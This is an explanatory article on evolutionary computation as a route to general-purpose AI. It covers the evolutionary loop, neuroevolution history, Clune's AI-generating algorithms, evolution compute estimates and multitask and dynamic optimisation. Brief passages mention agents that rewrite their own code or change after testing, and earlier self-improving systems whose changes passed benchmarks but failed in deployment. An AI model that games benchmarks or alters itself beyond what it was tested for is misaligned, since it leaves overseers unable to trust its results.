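# Evolutionary computation as a route to general-purpose AI

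## What are evolutionary computation and a general-purpose AI system?

Evolutionary computation (EC) is a family of search methods modeled on natural selection. A program holds a set of candidate solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and keeps the better ones. It repeats this until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. The candidates can be almost anything a computer can store and alter, such as a timetable, the shape of an antenna, a short program or the numbers inside a neural network. A general-purpose AI system is, roughly, one that performs a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. Chatbots that run on large language models are the familiar example.

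Some researchers now argue that EC is a natural tool for designing and improving general-purpose systems. The fullest statement of the argument is a survey by Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), *Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Enrichment of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The journal version, by Molina, Poyatos and colleagues, appeared in January 2025.

### The evolutionary loop

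The idea of solving problems by Darwinian means goes back to the 1950s, according to Eiben and Schoenauer (2005), in *Evolutionary Computing*. They give a general scheme that runs as follows:

1. Create a *population*, the set of candidates held at one time, usually at random.
2. Score every candidate with a *fitness function*, the rule that assigns each candidate a number.
3. Select parents, favouring those with higher scores.
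4. Make offspring by *variation*. *Crossover* combines parts of two or more parents; *mutation* makes a random change to one candidate.
5. Score the offspring.
6. Replace some or all of the old population with offspring, and return to step 3.

One pass through steps 3 to 6 is a generation.

Suppose the goal is a string of six bits with as many 1s as possible, so the fitness function counts the 1s. The parents 110010 and 001011 each score 3. Cutting both after the third bit and swapping the tails produces two children, 110011, which scores 4, and 001010, which scores 2. A mutation that flips the third bit of the better child gives 111011, which scores 5. If another mutation happened to flip the fourth bit, the string would reach the maximum score of 6.

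The toy problem shows how the two kinds of variation differ. Crossover rearranges what the parents already have. If the cut had fallen after the second bit, crossover would have produced 111011 in one step. But both parents have a 0 in fourth place, so only mutation can put a 1 there. Mutation makes changes at random, whether or not they help. Flipping one random bit in 111011 improves the string one time in six and damages it the other five, so the loop needs selection to discard the worse strings.

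Selection and replacement can each be done in several ways. In "roulette-wheel" selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so a single very high scorer can take over the population within a few generations. Tournament selection, which Eiben and Schoenauer describe as the most widely used method of their day, draws a few candidates at random and picks the best of them, so only their ranking matters. Replacement can let parents and offspring compete for places in the next generation. In the six-bit example, before the mutation, this would keep 110011 and one of the two parents. Replacement can also discard all the parents, which would keep 110011 and 001010. Only letting parents compete guarantees that the best score never falls.

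A population can lose its value if its candidates become too similar. If every string turns into 110011, crossing them yields nothing new, and the computer spends time scoring identical candidates. Specialists call this premature convergence, and they guard against it by increasing mutation or by lowering the scores of candidates that resemble each other too closely. Some methods also keep an *archive* of past candidates from which later ones can descend, so that a line that looks unpromising now remains available.

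According to Eiben and Schoenauer, computing fitness scores takes 99 per cent of the total computation in most real-world problems. The *evaluator*, which computes the score, is a trivial piece of code in the six-bit case, but elsewhere it may be a long simulation, another AI model or a person. The fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that enters the search, so if it measures the wrong thing, the loop will improve that instead of what was intended.

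Four classical families follow this scheme. Three arose separately in the 1960s and the fourth in the early 1990s, and they differ mainly in what they vary:

- Genetic algorithms, which John Holland introduced, typically vary strings of bits, by crossover and by flipping bits as in the example above.
- Evolution strategies, from Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany, vary lists of real numbers, mostly by adding random noise.
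- Evolutionary programming, from Lawrence Fogel, originally varied finite-state machines (simple automata that step between a fixed set of states), by mutation alone.
- Genetic programming varies programs or formulas, which it stores as trees so that crossover can swap whole branches.

The founders disagreed about crossover for a long time. Holland's followers considered it essential, while the early users of evolution strategies and evolutionary programming did not use it and later claimed it could do harm. By 2005 the general view was that its value depends on the problem, and that it helps if the pieces it exchanges are meaningful on their own. The families have also become less distinct, and researchers now treat them as variants of one method.

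### Weights, gradients and scores

To create an AI system, developers normally train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. Training means finding good weights, since the weights largely determine what the network outputs for a given input.

*Gradient-based training* uses calculus to find a network's weights. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, that multiplies the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and *w* is 4, then the output is 8 and the squared error is 4. The derivative of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (8 − 10) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so a small increase in *w* will lower the error. A step of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 raises *w* to 4.4 and the output to 8.8, which reduces the squared error to 1.44. In a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation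 computes such a derivative for every weight in one backward pass, even when there are billions of weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns from a very large and varied body of text, largely by predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In *post-training*, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on selected examples or use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. According to the report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and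 from extra computation when the model is used.

Reinforcement learning also works from scores, so it is the natural alternative to evolution. The usual methods for language models use those scores to compute gradients, which show how to change the weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Evolution can work without gradients. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues, 2025), says it needs only a way to evaluate "goodness". Evolution can therefore be used where no derivative exists, for instance in choosing how many layers a network should have. It also suits tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. The textbook compares this to a year-end bonus. An employee sees that the bonus is low but may have no idea which day's work was responsible.

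Evolution does not calculate which way to change each weight. With one weight this matters little, since a search could try 3.9 and 4.1 and find that 4.1 does better. With a billion weights, a single score for the whole network does not show which ones contributed to it, just as a score of 5 for 111011 does not show that the fourth bit is wrong. The search therefore needs many more trials.

Modern evolution strategies partly avoid this problem. They add random noise to all the weights at once, score many noisy copies and move the weights towards the noise that did well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that this amounts to estimating a gradient without backpropagation. The resulting direction is approximate, and each noisy copy requires a full evaluation.

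Older advice was cautious. Eiben and Schoenauer warned against using evolutionary methods to compete with good numerical methods on problems where those methods work, and Sloss and Gustafson (2019), in *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review*, called evolutionary methods "algorithms-of-last-resort". The number of parameters was a particular worry. CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy that tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, suits problems with fewer than about a thousand parameters, and Risi and colleagues find it still usable, with patience, up to around ten thousand. Language models have billions, but simpler evolution strategies have since worked at that scale, so size alone no longer rules out evolutionary methods.

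### What counts as general-purpose

General-purpose AI has no agreed definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a 2023 review of 28 academic and policy definitions, which found no convergence and much confusion between general-purpose systems, generative AI and foundation models (large models that serve as the base for others).

The evolutionary proposal rests on one definition in particular. Triguero and colleagues (2024), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, formulated it, and Poyatos and colleagues restate it word for word. A general-purpose AI system is an advanced AI system that can effectively perform a range of distinct tasks. Its degree of autonomy and ability then depends on several characteristics:

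- how well it adapts to, or performs on, new tasks that arise later;
- whether it shows competence in domains for which nobody intentionally trained it;
- whether it can learn from limited data;
- whether it proactively acknowledges its own limitations in order to do better.

To count as general-purpose, a system only has to handle a wide enough range of tasks. The listed characteristics are matters of degree, and a system can be weak on all of them and still qualify.

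Triguero and colleagues also distinguish two settings. In a *closed world*, the designer knows all the tasks in advance and has data for them. In an *open world*, new tasks may appear later, with little data or none. A closed-world example from the survey is A-MFEA-RL, a method that evolves neural networks to solve several reinforcement-learning environments at once. The search determines the architecture, the number of neurons in each layer and which layers the networks share, but the environments are fixed from the start. Generative AI is the survey's open-world example, because users give chatbots tasks that the developers didn't specify in advance.

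Whether a setting is open-world or closed-world depends on whether new tasks can arrive. NAT designs networks by transferring knowledge between tasks, but Poyatos and colleagues class it as closed-world because it has no mechanism for adapting to new ones. Triguero and colleagues call a setting closed if the task stays the same, even if the distribution of the data shifts.

The survey applies these terms loosely in places. It credits generative AI with every open-world characteristic, including proactive acknowledgment of its own limits. That is generous, because Triguero and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing system could diagnose itself to the degree they had in mind, and they gave confident false statements by language models as an example of the difficulty. Poyatos and colleagues also remark that the closed-world results to date consider only a single task. A-MFEA-RL is an exception,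 but taken strictly, the remark would exclude most of the closed-world methods they list from the definition.

Even applied strictly, the definition is much wider than "human-level AI". Triguero and colleagues reserve the term artificial general intelligence for a far more demanding goal, a system that can perform any task as efficiently and intelligently as a human. A small controller that copes with a handful of simulated environments can be a general-purpose AI system in their sense. It would probably not meet the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which requires "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of tasks, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). A success for evolution on "general-purpose AI" may therefore involve a very modest system, so it is necessary to check which system it was.

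### Three meanings of "evolving"

In one sense of "evolve", a designer evolves a system before release. For example, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. The search scores a population of model variants, moves the weights towards those that scored well, and ends before anyone uses the product.

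In another sense, a system evolves when it changes itself while in use. A *self-evolving agent* is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) that alters its own weights, memory, tools or code from experience. It can do this without running an evolutionary loop on itself. For example, an agent that writes itself a note after each job and consults its notes before the next one is changing without a population or selection among candidates. Developers also change systems after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they routinely fine-tune deployed models and connect them to fresh databases. Whether the agent or its developers make the change matters for testing, because an agent that changes itself may no longer be the one its developers tested.

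Writers also use "evolve" loosely to describe technical progress. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, writes in a summary that general-purpose AI capabilities "continue to evolve" thanks to new techniques applied after initial training. Even Triguero and colleagues write of the evolution of today's systems towards artificial general intelligence. Here the word means only that engineers are finding better methods, most of which are unrelated to evolutionary computation.

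## Why was evolution proposed as a route to general-purpose AI?

Natural evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence from scratch without a designer. Computers can run a simplified version of it, so for about sixty years some researchers have concluded that computers could evolve intelligence too. But natural evolution took place across a whole planet over hundreds of millions of years, and its success may also have depended on luck.

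### From the founders to the deep-learning laboratories

Some researchers have hoped to produce artificial intelligence through evolution since the field began. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh published *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* in 1966. Fogel thought that intelligent behaviour depends on prediction, so he evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), the founding text on genetic algorithms, lists artificial intelligence in its subtitle as an application, alongside biology and control. Rechenberg and Schwefel had a more practical purpose and used evolution strategies to improve engineering designs.

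Later researchers turned to evolving neural networks, an approach called neuroevolution. Two of the best-known groups worked at the University of Texas at Austin, under Risto Miikkulainen, and at the University of Central Florida, under Kenneth Stanley, his former doctoral student. Randal Olson's *Neuroevolution* (2012), a blog post for general readers, explains that the field arose because scientists wanted to use evolution to design programs "that could achieve human-level intelligence". The results it describes were much more modest, and each network did only one job. The Texas group had evolved networks that steer a rocket without fins, and the Florida group had evolved controllers for two-legged walking robots.

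By then evolutionary computation had its own institutions, such as the journal *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, founded in 1997, and the annual GECCO conference, begun in 1999. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report on a July 2021 Santa Fe Institute workshop for computer scientists and biologists, where more than one participant remarked that new work in the field rarely builds on the products of earlier work. Deep-learning researchers can start from a network that someone else has trained, but evolutionary computation had few standard ways of representing a solution, so there was less to reuse. The report also suggests that many in the field cared more about understanding evolution than about using it to solve practical problems.

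Evolutionary computation had a poor reputation outside its own field. Clune wrote in *AI-GAs* (2019) that many people in machine learning seemed to have concluded that evolutionary methods were not worth considering. Stanley told the Santa Fe workshop that evolutionary algorithms are often treated as secondary to gradient descent. Both are insiders and may perceive more neglect than a count of papers would show. Still, Clune was concerned enough to ask readers not to call his own proposal evolutionary, partly because he feared they would dismiss it unread.

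Interest revived in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI presented evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning. They spread the work over more than a thousand parallel processors, which suits evolution because each processor can score its own candidates and send back little more than the scores. Later that year, a group at Uber AI Labs that included Clune and Stanley used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve Atari-playing networks with over four million weights. Both results showed that evolution could train networks of a size that deep-learning researchers took seriously, though neither came near general-purpose AI.

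The revival also took researchers into industry labs. By the time of the Santa Fe workshop, Stanley was leading a team at OpenAI, and David Ha, who combined neuroevolution with reinforcement learning, was at Google Brain. Neither had much interest in defending evolution as a separate school. Stanley said the final algorithm need not be clearly evolutionary if researchers could carry evolution's main advantages over to other methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had once given evolutionary computation a 50 per cent chance of coming to dominate AI, but he explained at the workshop that he had meant evolution or some other radical departure.

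### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune made the most developed proposal of this period, which contrasts two ways of building general AI. On what Clune calls the manual path, researchers first discover the components of intelligence one at a time, such as memory modules, attention mechanisms and methods of exploration, and then combine them into one machine. Clune listed several dozen candidate components and doubted that anyone could assemble them, because components interact in unpredictable ways and the work might need a project like the Apollo programme, while scientists are rewarded for working in small teams and publishing often.

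The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much as possible of the design for itself. It has three "pillars":

- *Learning the architecture.* A search decides how to wire the network, in place of a human designer.
- *Learning the learning algorithm.* An outer loop adjusts how the network learns, so that it becomes quicker at picking up new tasks. Clune compares this to evolution, a slow process that produced animals able to learn fast.
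- *Generating the environments.* The system invents its own training tasks and presents them in a useful order. Clune considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

Clune had two main reasons for thinking this could work. The first was that machine learning had already moved from hand design to learning. In computer vision, researchers began by programming systems by hand, then designed only the visual features by hand and let an algorithm learn to use them, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from data, which worked best. Clune expected the design of learning systems to follow the same path. His second reason was that natural evolution had already produced human intelligence, which is why he called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work".

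An AI-GA's outer loop could follow gradients instead of using an evolutionary algorithm, and Clune gives examples that do. The proposal takes from biology the idea of a simple process that generates both problems and solvers, but leaves the choice of optimiser open. Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain and expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

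### The "next deep learning"

In *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, which covers a narrower subject than general-purpose AI, Miikkulainen (2019) argued that evolutionary computation was likely to be the "next deep learning". Neural networks had existed for decades before computers became fast enough to make them useful, and he believed that a million-fold increase in computing power had brought evolution to the same point.

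Miikkulainen's technical argument is that gradient-based training improves one solution by small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This training works well where there are plenty of examples of right answers. In design problems, nobody knows the right answer, and the space of possibilities is huge and full of local optima. A population explores many regions of that space at once, and crossover lets one line of search use a partial solution found by another. His main example is a 70-bit multiplexer, a circuit that uses six of its inputs to choose which of the other 64 to pass on. There are 2 to the power of 2⁷⁰ possible functions of 70 bits, a number that would be 95 light years long if printed in ordinary type. Evolution still finds the right circuit because it can exploit structure in the problem.

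In a longer version of the article, Miikkulainen (2020) added practical cases. A commercial system that evolved web pages and tested them on real visitors kept producing garish sign-up boxes that the human designers disliked. With one of these boxes, 45 per cent more visitors signed up than with the original. A search for the best way to grow basil kept reaching the researchers' limit of 18 hours of light a day. When they removed the limit, the search found that basil develops more flavour under constant light.

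These are good examples of evolution finding what people had overlooked, but each was a search for one design or strategy, judged by a measurable score. Miikkulainen forecast a boom in machine creativity, with applications in engineering, farming and health care. His article doesn't show how to get from such searches to a system that handles many unrelated tasks. The case that evolutionary computation could produce such a system still rested on the example of natural evolution.

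### The argument from natural evolution

In its simplest form, the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence and computers can run evolution, so computers can produce intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found two arguments behind such statements by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

One argument is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by one method or another. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before aeroplanes. But aeroplanes do not flap their wings, so the comparison is encouraging for AI in general without giving a reason to prefer evolution as the method.

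The other argument does support evolution as a method. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck to do so.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant amount of evolution in a reasonable time.
4. So evolution on computers will before long produce human-level intelligence.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The second addresses the objection that observers like us would see that evolution had succeeded in producing intelligence, however unlikely that success was. The third addresses the objection that the approach would take too many resources.

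### How much computation did evolution use?

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report that used several biological comparisons to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) quotes her derivation, which counts the calculations that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She measured these in floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications.

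She starts with the time since neurons appeared, around 600 million years ago, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. She then takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor and assumes that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. If each nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, together they perform 10²⁵ a second. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ operations.

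The nematode is a more reasonable choice than it seems. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second, slightly fewer than the worms. Humans were also absent for nearly all of the period, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same.

Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast, because she thought that AI would probably need far less computation. It serves mainly as an upper bound. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective from 2026. Cotra's estimate is 10¹⁸ times larger. (The article puts the evolutionary estimate at 10⁴⁵, which does not match her derivation.) The article also reports that the computation available for training has been growing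 about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 32 years, but much of the growth has come from higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying for three decades.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay evolution by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their stated inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. If that figure grew at the rate ordinary computers were then improving, it would increase about 10¹⁵ times in a century,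 only just reaching the bottom of their range.

Both estimates leave out the animals' environment, which a simulation would also have to include because a brain does nothing useful without something to see, eat or avoid. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* points out that simulating the environment could add almost nothing to the computation required or account for nearly all of it. Running the computer game Minecraft takes about 500 billion operations a second, which is negligible on this scale, whereas a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer. Shulman and Bostrom think that a simple artificial world would probably be enough, and perhaps work better than a faithful copy of nature. They note that AI programs have already developed in abstract settings such as symbolic mathematics and simple games. The Santa Fe participants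 were more doubtful, and several saw the richness of natural environments as a main source of the novelty that evolution produces. Stanley had evolved mazes together with agents that solve them, and both became more complex, but he conceded that the mazes would always remain mazes.

### What engineers can leave out

The usual reply to the objection that evolving AI would take too much computation is that natural evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Engineers can skip whole stages. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, which may have taken up much of natural evolution. Natural evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, which a program could learn to avoid.

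Engineers can also choose what to select for. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and greater intelligence often does not improve either. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defenses against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a designer could instead select using a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

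That suggestion is hard to carry out. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would score zero, so there would be no basis for choosing among them. A series of easier tests would help only if its designer knew which early abilities lead to intelligence, and those abilities may not look like intelligence. Selecting for the wrong ones could lead the search to a dead end. Clune concludes that ambitious goals need a process without a fixed target.

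Shulman and Bostrom say that all these shortcuts could reduce the computation required by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they know of no good way to estimate which. A reduction of as much as 10^30 might be necessary. They therefore doubt that the argument for evolution as a method succeeds, and consider the more general argument from problem difficulty easier to defend, though it also depends on the premise about luck.

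### Was evolution lucky?

The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not by itself show that this outcome was likely, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it happened. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet whether it produces intelligence on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an *observation selection effect*, and Shulman and Bostrom criticize earlier versions of the evolutionary argument for ignoring it.

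How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms.

The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times more likely than tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails. If you also accept the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails is then a hundred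 times more likely before you look, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption almost eliminates the objection. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so under this assumption our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find it objectionable to nearly settle a biological question without looking at any biology. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does.

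Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is not evidence for or against intelligence being easy to evolve, so we need other evidence. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals in other lineages. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. So the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain was probably not a fluke. This doesn't show that the earlier or later steps were likely, because the wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which may themselves have been a stroke of luck, and no other living lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

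Timing provides the other kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, a large part of the time the planet can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it would be odd for us to appear so late. It would also be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star. Carter inferred that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, typically, than planets stay habitable, and that we are among the lucky exceptions.

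The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to a row of locks that someone has one hour to pick by trial and error. In the attempts that succeed, the hard locks all take about equally long, even if one would normally take a day and another a century, and the time left over is about as long as one of these intervals. Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, which suggests a small number of lucky steps. With seven, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. At most one lucky step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

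But this limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom accept that intelligence may still be exceedingly difficult to evolve, and claim only that many particular ways in which it could be difficult are now unlikely. More recently, Dan Mills and colleagues proposed an alternative model with no hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). In Smithsonian Magazine's article on the work, *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*, Mills says that the transitions leading to humans "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time". If that is right, the premise about luck is much more likely to be true, though repeating evolution would take just as much computation.

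### What happened instead

Engineers can now avoid both objections by starting with a trained model and using evolution to improve it, an option that was not available in 2012. They then do not need to repeat the history of the nervous system, and it does not matter how lucky that history was. However, the original argument no longer applies, because a language model gets its general abilities from gradient-based training on text that people wrote. Success would show that evolution can improve a capable system, which is a weaker claim than that it can produce one from a random start.

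Gradient-trained language models became the main route to general-purpose AI. People designed their architecture and learning algorithms, and most of the early training material was human writing, so none of Clune's three pillars was necessary. The manual path also didn't require the dozens of separate components he had feared. He had allowed that a few simple principles might be enough, and said that this would vindicate his approach more than the manual one. That gives his forecast too much credit, because people found the principles by hand. His underlying belief that learning and computation would beat hand-built parts has held up much better. He set no date for general AI, so his prediction about which path gets there first could still come true in some form.

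Miikkulainen's forecast that evolution would become the next deep learning did not come true. Deep learning itself grew enormously and took over many of the creative tasks he had expected evolution to handle. He has since adapted, co-authoring the 2025 work by Qiu and colleagues that uses evolution strategies to fine-tune language models.

Evolutionary researchers have changed their argument accordingly. In the position paper *Evolutionary Computation*, Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2025) present evolution as an "alternative and complementary framework" for generating new things. They argue that models trained by gradients tend to stay close to their training data, while evolution can make larger leaps. Their examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve computer programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. In all three, a language model writes the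 variations, so the examples support "complementary" better than "alternative".

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that David Ha co-founded after leaving Google, still pursues the older ambition. In June 2026 it announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves how AI is made. The laboratory builds on earlier projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a collaboration with Clune's group at the University of British Columbia. The company describes a sequence in which models designed for use as agents power an automated scientist, which builds better models, until agents write and test their successors' code. It also reports failures from its earlier systems, such as changes that passed benchmarks but then failed in deployment.

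Sakana AI's appeal to nature differs from Clune's. The company argues in its announcement that human cognition "did not emerge from limitless resources" but from evolution under strict constraints, and that a company with modest computing power should work in the same way. Although a single brain is efficient, the search that produced it was not, if Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations is even roughly right. The company's example of efficiency is ShinkaEvolve, a system for evolving programs that solved an optimisation problem with only 150 samples. It needed so few because language models generated its variations, and other developers had already used vast amounts of computation to train those models.

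## Which research areas does the proposal draw on?

Poyatos and colleagues base their case on the record of evolutionary methods in narrow AI systems, not on natural evolution. These methods have already helped to tune settings, select input data and design networks. They argue that general-purpose systems pose harder versions of the same problems. Most of their survey lists what a general-purpose system needs and, for each need, names a branch of evolutionary computation that might help.

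### Designing a system or enriching it

In this arrangement, an inner AI system performs the tasks, while an outer evolutionary search alters that system and scores the result. The search can design the inner system in three ways. It can tune *hyperparameters*, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step. It can select the learning algorithm or type of network. Or it can build the algorithm itself from basic operations.

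The search can also *enrich* a system that already exists. Following the classification by Triguero and colleagues, Poyatos and colleagues give five routes:

- finding new behaviours when the environment or the data changes;
- generating training examples, or whole training environments, where real data is scarce;
- learning to learn, which means carrying over knowledge from related tasks so that a new one needs less data;
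- active learning, in which the system picks out the examples that a person should label;
- cooperation, in which several models exchange what they have learned.

The survey matches nine needs of a general-purpose system to evolutionary research areas. Five of the matches give the flavour:

| What the system needs | Evolutionary area | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| To keep up with tasks that change | Dynamic optimisation | These methods already deal with goals that move during the search |
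| To perform several tasks at once | Multitask optimisation | A solution to one task may contain a useful piece for another |
| To handle new tasks with little data | Quality-diversity search | A varied stock of good solutions is more likely to include one that fits |
| To configure itself | Architecture search and genetic programming | Evolution can vary structures and programs, which have no derivative |
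| To run cheaply | Evolutionary pruning | A search can find parts of a network that it can do without |

These are reasons to try evolution, but none of them shows that it would do better than the alternatives. For each need, Poyatos and colleagues name an established field of machine learning, such as continual learning for changing tasks and few-shot learning for new ones. Most work in those fields trains networks with gradients, and the survey contains no experiment that compares evolution with gradient-based training.

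### Several tasks in one population

*Evolutionary multitask optimisation* runs a single population on several tasks at once. All candidates share one encoding, so the program can decode any candidate as a solution to any of the tasks. In a common version, the program assigns each candidate to the task it performs best on and then scores it only on that task, which saves evaluations. Parents usually come from the same task, but the program occasionally crosses parents from different tasks, which is how solutions pass between tasks.

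Suppose the six-bit problem above is task A, with the target 111111, and a second task, B, has the target 111000. A string's score is the number of bits that match its task's target. The best string for A is currently 001111, which scores 4, and the best for B is 111010, which scores 5. If the program joins the first half of B's string to the second half of A's, the child is 111111, which solves task A. Without the exchange, A's string would have needed mutations in both of its first two bits.

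This worked because the two targets have the same first half. If B's target were 000111, good strings for B would begin with 000, and the same crossing would produce 000111, which scores only 3 on task A. Specialists call this negative transfer. Some newer methods guard against it by estimating during the run how much each pair of tasks gains from exchange, and crossing them less often when the gain is small.

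For neural networks, the string describes a network, so crossover in A-MFEA-RL, the survey's multitask method for reinforcement learning, can copy part of one task's network into another's. Poyatos and colleagues see two practical difficulties. Large models need very long encodings, and some tasks take much longer to score than others. One remedy for slow scoring is a *surrogate*, a model that quickly predicts a candidate's score. A surrogate trained on a faster task may help with a slower one.

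Evolutionary transfer optimisation, which the survey treats as a separate area, deals with tasks that arrive one after another. These tasks have no shared population in which to exchange solutions, but the search can still start from solutions to earlier problems. XferNAS, one of the survey's open-world examples, combines knowledge from several earlier tasks to generate a network architecture for a new one.

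### A goal that moves

*Evolutionary dynamic optimisation* deals with problems in which the fitness function changes during the search. An ordinary search performs badly on such problems because it is designed to converge. Suppose every string in the population has become 111111 when the target changes to 000111. All of them now score 3, and since they are identical, crossover produces no new strings. A population that had kept some variety might still contain 000101, which scored only 2 under the old target but scores 5 under the new one.

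The program first has to detect a change in the goal, which it can do by periodically rescoring a few old candidates. If an unchanged candidate's score differs, either the goal has changed or the evaluator is noisy. To restore variety, the program can raise the mutation rate or add random new candidates. Some methods keep several separate groups in different regions of the search space, so that one is likely to be near the new goal. Others keep an archive of earlier successful candidates, which helps when old conditions return, as seasonal demand does.

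How far the target moves also matters. If it changes from 111111 to 111110, the old solution is an excellent starting point. If it changes to 000000, the old solution scores 0 while a random string scores 3 on average, so it would be better to restart the search.

Dynamic optimisation is a looser match for general-purpose AI than it seems, because only the current goal counts and a method can abandon the old solution without penalty. Poyatos and colleagues want a system that adapts to new tasks and keeps its performance on previous ones. An archive of separate solutions can provide that, but a single network that overwrites its weights to follow the new goal may not, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Scoring old candidates again also takes far more computation for a language model than for six-bit strings.

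Both areas remain active. In a newer technique, a neural network trained on many sample problems adjusts an optimiser while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists work from 2025 and 2026 that extends this technique to dynamic and multitask problems.

### From growing networks to searching for them

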